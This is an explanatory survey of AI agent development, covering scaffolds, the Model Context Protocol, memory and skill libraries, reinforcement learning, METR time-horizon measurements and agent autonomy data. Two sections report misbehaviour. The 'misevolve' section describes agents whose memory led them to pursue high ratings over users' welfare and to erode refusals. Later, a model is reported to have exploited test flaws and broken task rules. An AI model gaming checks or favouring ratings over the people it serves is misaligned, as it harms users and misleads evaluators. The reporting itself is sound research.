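In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) measured the problem in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make increasingly advanced tools. They adapted AutoGPT to the game and gave it GPT-4 and descriptions of its surroundings. AutoGPT took 92 rounds on average to make a wooden tool and never made a diamond one in three attempts of 160 rounds each. Their own agent, Voyager, used the same model and made a wooden tool in 6 rounds. The comparison may slightly favour Voyager, since AutoGPT wasn't designed for Minecraft, but the gap is so large that the scaffold must account for much of it.

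### One connection for many services

Even a good scaffold could use only the services that developers had connected it to. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (25 November 2024) pointed out that every new data source needed its own custom connection. Linking ten AI applications to a hundred services this way requires 1,000 connections. With a common standard, developers write 110 pieces of software, one for each application and one for each service.

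The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is such a standard. A developer writes a small program, called a server, for a service such as a calendar or a database. As the programmer Simon Willison (2024) explained, the server gives the model a list of tools, along with resources (material to include in the record) and ready-made prompts. Each tool comes with a description of the input it needs. When the model writes a request to use a tool called "search" with the query "otters", the application passes the request to the server, which runs the search and returns the result. The application then adds the result to the record like any other observation. Anthropic's first servers included ones for Google Drive, the messaging service Slack, GitHub and a program that controls a web browser.

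The loop is the same whatever the server connects to. An agent that has just read a calendar can use a laboratory database next, if someone has written a server for it and the user has granted access. Whoever writes the server need not work for the model's developer or for the service. Stein found an unofficial Google Calendar server that appeared on 5 December 2024, ten days after the protocol's launch. Anthropic and OpenAI added their own calendar tools in April and August 2025. A developer that tests a model before release cannot know everything the model will be able to act on a year later, because other people will write many of the tools in the meantime.

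The protocol's July 2026 version also changed how agents keep track of a task across several requests. In the design described in Model Context Protocol (2026), a shop's server can give the model an identifier for a new shopping basket, which the model includes each time it adds an item. The server no longer has to maintain a continuous session, and the model can pass the identifier to other tools. A server can also interrupt a request to ask for confirmation, for example before deleting three files, which gives a user who reads the question a chance to stop a mistake. The server may ask only while it is handling something that the user or agent started.

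By then developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). In August 2026 Anthropic began testing a similar standard for physical equipment such as microscopes, robotic arms and liquid-handling machines.

### What an agent can learn after release

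The next user of the electricity agent may also have a scanned bill. The model's training is over, but the agent can still handle the second bill better if something from the first task is saved. This can happen in at least six ways.

| What the agent keeps | What persists | Who can inspect it | Whether it carries over to a new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes within a task | A summary of progress, until the task ends | Anyone with access to the record | Only within that task |
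| Memory files | Text about earlier tasks and users | The operator, and users if the product shows them | Facts rarely do; habits may, sometimes wrongly |
| Written reflections | Short lessons from failed attempts | Anyone with access to the memory | If the lesson is general enough |
| Skill library | Programs that worked, with descriptions | Anyone who can read code | To similar settings, and to other agents |
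| Self-written tools | Software the agent can call again | Anyone who can read code, though flaws are easy to miss | Easily, even where the tool is unsuitable |
| Updated weights | Changes to the model's parameters | Nobody by simply reading them; people have to run tests | Often, in ways that are hard to predict |

WebGPT's summary of its earlier steps is an example of notes kept within a task. A memory file can be just as simple, such as a line recording that this household's bills are sometimes scans. The scaffold saves the line and adds it to the prompt when a similar request arrives. The model can then use it without further training, through in-context learning, the same ability that let GPT-3 pick up a task from examples.

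*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has an agent learn from failed attempts by writing advice for itself. An evaluator judges each attempt at a task. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to try instead. The scaffold then resets the task, and the agent starts again with this advice in its prompt. In ALFWorld, the evaluator could be a simple rule that triggered a reflection if the agent repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or took more than 30 actions.

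With up to 12 rounds of this, the agent solved 130 of the 134 household tasks. Without reflections, it stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On a question-answering test, written reflections raised the agent's score by 8 percentage points more than showing it only its previous attempt.

These results are impressive, but the agent was repeating tasks it had just failed, in a simulation that could be reset. In the question-answering test, it was also told after each attempt whether its answer was correct. An agent that cancels the wrong energy contract can't retry the decision, and it might never learn that it made a mistake. It is also unclear how much learning where one household keeps its spatula helps with other tasks.

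Shinn and colleagues usually kept between one and three reflections, because models at the time could not take in much text. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still uses the method with a limit of three, and each new reflection replaces the oldest once the limit is reached. Such a small memory is easy to inspect, but it eventually loses good lessons along with bad ones.

### Voyager's library of skills

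Voyager stored working programs instead of advice. It had no final goal beyond discovering "as many diverse things as possible", and it combined three components:

- A curriculum, in which GPT-4 proposed the next task based on the agent's possessions, its surroundings and its earlier successes and failures. An agent in a desert might start with sand and cactus before looking for iron.
- A cycle of writing and correcting code. GPT-4 wrote a program for the task and the game ran it. The model then revised the program using error messages and reports such as needing two more planks. A separate GPT-4 prompt judged whether the task was complete. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moved on to another task.
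- A skill library, which stored each successful program under a description of what it did. For a new task, the software retrieved the five most relevant programs, and GPT-4 could build on them.

Voyager discovered 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. It was the only one to make a diamond tool, though it did so in one of three runs. Replacing its curriculum with a random one cut the number of items by 93%, and removing the check on whether a task was complete cut it by 73%. This supports the view that AutoGPT's main problems were that it chose tasks poorly and misjudged whether it had completed them.

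The researchers then put the agents in a new Minecraft world with no items and gave them four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and AutoGPT in none. When AutoGPT was given Voyager's library, it succeeded in 4, so skills one agent had learned helped another. Without the library, Voyager succeeded in 11 but needed more rounds. In this test the library mainly saved time, and the rest of the scaffold mattered more.

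The new world was still Minecraft, with the same rules and commands, so this is weak evidence that skills transfer between domains. Voyager also relied on ready-made functions for moving and mining and could not see the game. It made mistakes, such as setting itself the task of making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game.

*Odyssey* (2024) also tested a skill library in the same game, and an agent using it obtained a diamond within ten minutes in 92.5% of attempts. By 2026 such methods were ordinary engineering. Van Duijn and colleagues list managing skills among the routine jobs of a harness, and they describe a shift in emphasis from learning during training to learning during use. For longer-term memory, their book covers further training, long contexts with compression, and explicit management of stored information.

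An agent can also turn a program into a tool, with a description and required inputs, that it or other agents can call through MCP. AI systems already help write many of the tools people publish. Stein detected AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026, mostly in projects that people had started.

Some methods improve a model by updating its weights. In one of them, Absolute Zero, the model invents programming problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. What it learns takes up no space in the prompt, but nobody can delete an unwanted behavior from the weights as they could delete a line from a memory file.

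### When experience changes behaviour

An agent that learns from experience may no longer behave like the one its developer tested. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined this systematically. They describe an agent, θ, as a model, a memory, a set of tools and a workflow (the order in which the system performs its steps). After each task, a function f updates one or more of these parts:

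θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

where τ is the record of the task and r is the feedback. Designers usually choose f to improve performance. If the feedback covers only whether the code works or the customer is happy, nothing in this process rewards the agent for continuing to refuse harmful requests.

Shao and colleagues had an agent built on the large open-weight model Qwen3-Coder work through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and write down strategies that had helped. They then gave it requests for harmful code. Adding the strategies to its prompt lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised its rate of harmful compliance from 0.6% to 20.6%. (With the strategies, the remaining quarter of responses were neither refusals nor successes.) The model's weights were the same in both conditions. Any long block of programming advice might have part of this effect, whether or not the agent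 had learned it from experience, but the result is the same for a user who leaves the memory switched on.

Memory also led agents to pursue good ratings at the expense of the people they served. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them. In a medical case where past feedback favoured reassurance, the agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had scored well in the past but harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, none of the models chose these actions.

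The researchers wrote these histories to be misleading, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. A simulation of 100 customer conversations is more realistic. The agent behaved steadily for the first 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, which a test at round 50 would not have detected.

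Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced harmful choices in the 40 cases from 72% to 51%. In the programming experiment, the same instruction raised refusals from 54% to 67%, still far below the original 99%.

Tools that agents wrote for one task could be unsafe in another. One agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Eight models were tested on 25 pairs of tasks, in which an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. They behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Agents were even worse at judging other people's software. When Shao and colleagues gave agents popular programs containing hidden malicious code, the best model refused to turn the programs into tools only 7% of the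 time. Explicitly instructing agents to check for safety beforehand raised this to 69%.

Changing the workflow had a similar effect, even though the change looked harmless. An automatic search for better programming performance produced a system that wrote three answers and selected one. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36% to 6%. The selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful one.

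Updates to the weights reduced safety more gradually. In Absolute Zero models, the share of safe responses fell as self-training continued, even when the problems the models invented contained nothing explicitly harmful. Another agent, trained to operate a computer, initially refused harmful instructions and avoided fraudulent websites, but after training itself on its own failures, it carried out such instructions and clicked on the sites. Extra safety training after self-training raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

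## 2024 to 2026: models are trained to finish long tasks

AutoGPT, which ran on GPT-4, rarely finished long tasks, even though GPT-4 could do most of the individual steps. Much of the reason is that small error rates compound. An agent that never corrects a mistake completes n steps with probability pⁿ, where p is its reliability per step. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would hardly be noticeable in a single step, but it raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%.

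The formula also gives the length of task the agent completes half the time. With an error rate of ε per step, this is about 0.69/ε steps, or 69 steps at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Halving the error rate doubles the length. So if developers cut the error rate by the same percentage every year, the length grows exponentially, even if the model never suddenly gains a new ability.

Recovering from errors improves these odds. A programming agent that runs its tests after each change detects many of its mistakes. If it detects and repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves lasting damage, and success on the 100-step task rises from 37% to 90% even though each step is no more reliable. The real gain is a bit smaller because repairs take extra steps. But the agent can recover only from errors it can detect and undo, so it can do little about an email already sent to the wrong person.

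### Training on results that software can check

The kind of human feedback used to train InstructGPT suits short answers. Contractors can rank several replies to a question in minutes, but judging a hundred-step programming job could take them most of a day. For some tasks, software can check the result instead, by comparing a maths answer with the known one or running a program's tests. Developers can have a model attempt such tasks many thousands of times and use reinforcement learning to make the successful attempts more likely, without anyone having to demonstrate the steps.

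OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, gave the wider public access to a model trained this way. It wrote a long chain of reasoning before answering. ReAct had used examples in the prompt to get models to write out their thoughts, whereas o1's training directly rewarded reasoning that led to correct answers. OpenAI reported that accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. Users could therefore get better answers from the same model by paying for more computation.

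OpenAI kept most of the details secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a description of the training. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward r. The training then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes an answer's tokens more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, A is about +1.7 for each right answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model can only learn from problems it already solves some of the time, so developers need harder tasks as it improves.

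DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without human examples of reasoning. During training, its score on AIME, a maths competition for American school students, rose from 16% to 71%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to recheck its work and switch methods partway through. This form of error recovery developed because it led to more right answers.

It is less clear how much this training helped models complete longer tasks. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that scaled-up reinforcement learning might have produced agents that completed eight-hour software tasks half the time by then. Agents had actually reached that success rate only on tasks of a little over two hours. Progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump. Later measurements with more long tasks suggested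 that progress was faster than that, but still fairly smooth.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the same measurements, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. The reasoning is plausible, since a company can multiply a small budget by ten much more easily than a large one. The published measurements showed no such slowdown as of November 2026.

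This kind of training works best where results are quick and easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes gains in coding and maths to it. Developers find it harder to use for work like choosing a new research direction, where success has no exact definition and can't be confirmed quickly. Harmful tasks can be as easy to check as harmless ones. Software can confirm that an attack on a test computer worked about as easily as it can confirm that a repair did.

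### Models learn to use a screen

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer as a person does. It uses the usual loop, but each observation is a screenshot and each action is an input such as a click at certain coordinates or typed text. This greatly enlarges the action space, because an agent that can use a screen can use almost any program that people use, even if nobody has written a connection for it.

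Anthropic reported that it had trained the model on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and that the skill carried over to others. The model still did poorly on OSWorld, a test of everyday tasks in ordinary software. Working from screenshots, it completed 15% of the tasks, while people complete about 72%. Three months later, the model behind OpenAI's Operator reached 38%. Software can check many of these tasks too, for example by confirming that the right file exists at the end, so developers could apply the same reinforcement learning to them.

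Operator, which used a web browser on the user's behalf, came out in January 2025. OpenAI's deep research followed in February. It did roughly what WebGPT had done, but spent up to half an hour searching and reading before it wrote a report with references. Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming agent, the same month, and OpenAI released a new programming agent called Codex in May. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent combined the browser, the research tool and a command line in one product, so an agent could now do several kinds of work in response to one request.

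OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes agents that work independently for "minutes or hours", calling tools and revising what they have done. Even OpenAI's own staff kept ChatGPT as their default AI tool for the first few months after Codex's public release.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, measures tasks by how long they take people. This is more precise than saying that an agent can work for "minutes or hours", partly because a slow agent might need hours for an easy job. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that an agent completes half the time. METR estimates it in four steps.

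1. METR times people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that valid times were missing for 29% of the tasks. METR used an expert's figure for these.
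2. METR runs the agent. The agent attempts each task six times, with limits on time and on the amount of text, and software scores the results. Human reviewers check successes that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a curve for each model, using the equation ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t. Here p is the probability of success and t is the task's length. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. A high α means a more capable model, and a high β means that success falls quickly as tasks get longer. Large families of similar tasks count for less per task, so that they don't dominate the result.
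4. METR reads off the horizons. At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and the horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quoted METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 when the model came out: a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. With t in minutes, these figures imply an α of about 4.0 and a β of about 0.56, which determine the rest of the curve.

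| Time a person needs | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The gap between the two horizons matters to anyone who wants to let an agent work unsupervised. GPT-5 had a "two-hour" horizon, but a user who could tolerate only one failure in five would have had to limit it to tasks of less than half an hour.

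The two horizons are not independent measurements, because two numbers determine the whole curve. METR (2026) points out that if a new model improves only on the longest tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the model's 80% horizon even though it does no worse on any task.

The method does not explain why agents fail. If errors occurred at a constant rate, as in the calculation at the start of this section, success would fall exponentially with task length and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon would then be 44 minutes rather than 25. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the two kinds of curve on a large collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Both curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons, so the choice between them makes little difference for a rough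 estimate.

Compounding random errors explain only part of why models fail at long tasks. If they explained every failure, GPT-5's time horizon of about two hours would mean that it succeeds about half the time on each two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many tasks contain something the model cannot do, so trying again would not help.

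A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, though people often take it to mean how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person in the comparison is new to the project, like a freelancer on a first day, and would probably be slower than an employee who knows the code. METR defines a task as a coherent unit of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task.

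### From 50 minutes to the limit of the test

The March 2025 paper reported a time horizon of about 50 minutes for the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

By the end of 2025 the test was running out of hard tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The new tasks changed the results considerably for some models.

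| Model | 50% horizon, old tasks | 50% horizon, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% even though the model had not changed. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the choice of tasks and random variation between runs. Opus 4.5's confidence interval was still wide, from under 3 hours to about 12 hours.

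The trend became steeper because older models moved down and newer ones moved up. With a doubling time of seven months, horizons double 12/7 times a year, so they grow by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 10 a year. After two years, an agent with a five-hour horizon would reach about 54 hours at the slower rate, or less than seven working days. At the faster rate, it would reach about 500 hours, or roughly three months of full-time work.

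METR's data support both rates, depending on the starting date and the tasks.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Growth per year | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 10 times | 89 days | 17 times |

METR rounds 196 days to seven months. It did not test models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so the 2019 row uses those models' old results in both cases. These estimates are easy to confuse. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's original plot as four months, but the original figure was seven, and about four months is the later estimate for models since 2023.

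The next models exceeded what the test could reliably measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is close to Opus 4.5's estimate, and the upper end is more than a week and a half of full-time work. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. In May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with these tasks.

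Cheating also became a problem. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs where the model exploited flaws in the test or broke the task's rules. METR detected such cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Reinforcement learning on automatic checks probably encourages this behaviour, since it rewards anything that passes the check. Evaluators who count these runs as successes credit the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may miss that the model could have done the work honestly.

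For the strongest models, METR turned to written judgments and smaller sets of hard tasks. Claude Mythos 5 attempted 38 of the hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model had solved before, according to METR (2026). METR could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

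*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the update of 20 November 2026, extended the measurements to more open-ended tasks and to tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. According to the update's full title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

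### Do the human times hold up?

The accuracy of a horizon depends on the human times used to calculate it. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested METR's assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks, they replaced log₂ t in the equation with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), fitted to the data and shared by all the models. They judged the curve by how well it predicted results they had held back.

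The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that half-hour tasks in this collection were barely harder for AI agents than tasks that take a few minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's plot. Some of the progress between GPT-4 and the first models with half-hour horizons was thus less impressive than it looked.

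This critique has little effect on the recent trend, because the relationship is close to a straight line above 30 minutes, where all the leading models of 2025 and 2026 fall. Nguyen and Fithian also say they do not challenge the exponential growth itself. They propose that METR publish the curve alongside the horizons, which would show whether an hour still means the same thing when longer tasks are added.

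METR treats each task's human time as exactly known and ignores people who tried and failed. A second check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), included the failed attempts and the uncertainty from having so few people per task. Counting the failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone underestimate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon anywhere from about 2 to 12 hours.

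The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, since multiplying all the horizons by the same factor shifts the trend up or down without changing its slope. An error of 2.3 times is a little over one doubling, so it would change the date at which agents reach a given horizon by about eight months on the slow trend and four on the fast one.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler gives the example of METR assigning stronger professionals to the harder tasks. Those professionals would finish faster, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would underestimate recent models more than old ones. Outsiders can't test this without more data from METR. The 26 long tasks that METR never timed people on raise a similar worry, though their lengths could be either overestimated or underestimated.

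The trend is also a less reliable guide to the future than its straight line suggests. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. The curves fit about equally well and were similar for past dates, but they gave very different predictions. Any forecast from the plot of when agents will manage month-long tasks therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve.

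### Weaker results where feedback is slow

METR's standard tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, as do the tasks that suit reinforcement learning. The measure could overstate models' general ability because it tests them on the kind of work developers train them to do most effectively. METR found in its original paper that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later found that their performance was substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

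The November update tested this directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Mythos 5 showed a similar weakness in June on an open-ended research task, where it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

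These are weaknesses of judgment, where evidence of a bad choice may reach the agent only weeks later, or never. Models are improving here too. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But the newer models' designs are evidently still some way from ones METR would use, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

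OpenAI's reports on how its own staff use agents provide evidence from outside the benchmark. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This doesn't establish a time horizon of several days, because a time horizon needs a success rate and the definition of an intern doesn't include one. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* also points out that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

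OpenAI's second report in the series, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), appeared on 18 November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Results varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

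The writer Ramez Naam (2026) used these data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's plot is badly misleading. Naam calculates that METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal 80% horizon for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Another comparison sets a horizon of 26.7 hours against an OpenAI figure 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes.

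An 80% horizon of twelve minutes is consistent with 46% success on tasks of two to four hours. If the 50% horizon is around two and a half hours, β is about 0.38, compared with 0.56 for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. Success at OpenAI thus falls more slowly as tasks get longer, but it starts lower on short tasks, many of which fail for reasons other than length.

Part of Naam's gap probably comes from differences in how the two sets of horizons were estimated. Naam derived the METR-side estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, because METR's own tasks cannot measure such long horizons reliably. The human times may also differ. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, a job that takes one of them 30 minutes might take METR's freelancer two hours. The same agent's horizon would then appear four times shorter by OpenAI's estimates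 than by METR's.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible requests, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks that employees hand over cannot be done as described, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent cannot reach 80% at any task length. Real employees write confusing and broken tasks, which METR removes from its collection.

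These differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of 33, though. The direction of the gap also fits METR's own results on messy work and those of the research group Epoch AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on Epoch AI's own tasks. METR's trend is good evidence that agents are improving quickly at self-contained software tasks, but a manager deciding how long a job to hand over unsupervised would do better to start from the 12-minute figure.

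## 2025 and 2026: what agents do in use, and how much they are left to do alone

Benchmarks such as METR's measure what an agent can do when researchers give it a whole task, but not which tasks people give agents in ordinary work or how closely they then watch them. The broadest evidence on those tasks comes from Stein, who surveyed 177,436 tools that developers published for agents through the Model Context Protocol between November 2024 and February 2026.

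Stein began with 73,338 candidate servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of agent tools. Stein then removed duplicates, servers with no GitHub stars, and entries that were documentation or unrelated code, which left 19,388. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted their tools by effect (perception, reasoning or action) and by the kind of work they help with. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning checked 100 tools each. They agreed with Claude's labels for effect 81% of the time and for kind of work 78% of the time.

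Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Finance and business management came second, with 18% of the tools and 5% of the downloads.

Most of the published tools only read or analyse data. Tools that can take actions are 36% of the total, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, the rise was steeper, from 21% to 71%. The main cause was general-purpose software that lets an agent control a browser or computer. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that can take actions. So agents increasingly act on the open web, where nobody has limited what they can do, rather than through tools restricted to a narrow task, such as moving a calendar entry.

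Stein estimated the stakes by matching the tools to occupations in a US government database in which workers rate the consequences of their own decisions. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as systems administration. In medicine, Stein found tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions. The exception was finance, where the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many of the new servers handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer is hard to reverse.

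AI systems also help write the tools. By February 2026, 62% of new servers showed signs of AI help, up from 6% 13 months earlier. Claude Code accounts for 69% of the servers where Stein detected such help. Stein counts a server if its project files contain even one labelled trace of AI help, such as a settings file for a programming agent. The figure therefore excludes unlabelled help, and it doesn't distinguish between servers written entirely by AI and those where AI corrected a single line.

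### What download counts leave out

Stein calls downloads a proxy for use, but they are a rough one. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had download figures. These figures count installations, so a tool that is installed once and called a thousand times by an agent adds only one download. A company that sets up a fresh virtual machine for every job adds one each time. The figures leave out connections built into chatbots, servers that run on a provider's own computers and companies' private tools. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, rather than what businesses run every day.

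The 65% figure for action tools also depends on Stein's assumption that each installation of a server counts as one use of every tool on it. Stein assumes this because people download whole servers, which usually contain several tools. If a calendar server has one tool that reads appointments and three that create, move and delete them, installing it adds one use of a perception tool and three uses of action tools, even if the owner only uses it to read appointments. The shift towards action is probably real, given how much of it came from tools for controlling computers, but an agent can also use a browser only to read.

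Software's 90% share of downloads probably overstates its share of what agents do. General-purpose tools made up 45% of downloads over the whole period. If 90% of downloads were for software and IT, at least 35% must have been for tools that were both general-purpose and classed as software and IT. A browser tool in that group might be used mostly to compare hotels. On Smithery, which records some actual use, the IT share was 80%. Stein's comparison with other studies gives even lower figures.

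| Data | Period | Share for computing and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Workers worldwide | 2023–2024 | 2% |
| Queries to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent | July–October 2025 | 30% |
| Conversations on Claude's website | November 2025 | 36% |
| Requests from other companies' software to Claude | November 2025 | 52% |
| Text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models | May–November 2025 | 58% |
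| Downloads of public agent tools | November 2024–February 2026 | 92% |

Stein's own figure is 92% here because the comparison groups tools by occupation. The share is highest where the users are developers and lowest for a browser agent that anyone can use for tasks such as booking a flight. All the figures are far above computing's share of the workforce, so the evidence supports saying that agents do a lot of programming, but not that 90% of agent use is software.

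The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents in use, is similarly ambiguous. Stein reports that an edition covering 67 systems put about three-quarters of them in software engineering or computer use. An agent that operates a computer could be doing almost any office job, so this category doesn't separate programming from other work.

### How long agents run, and who is watching

Stein's survey measures agents' action space but doesn't show how autonomous they are, because the same tool can run with or without a person approving each call. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has more direct evidence on autonomy. Because Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, the company could follow whole sessions and time each turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts.

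The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew longer. One turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes at the start of October 2025, and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. That threshold then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, but warns that the two figures measure different things.

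Agents usually work several times faster than people, so a 45-minute turn may already cover a job that would take a person five hours. A short turn is also weak evidence of how much a user trusts the agent, since fixing a typo takes a short turn regardless of trust.

Data on Anthropic's own staff are more persuasive. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, these staff know the product unusually well.

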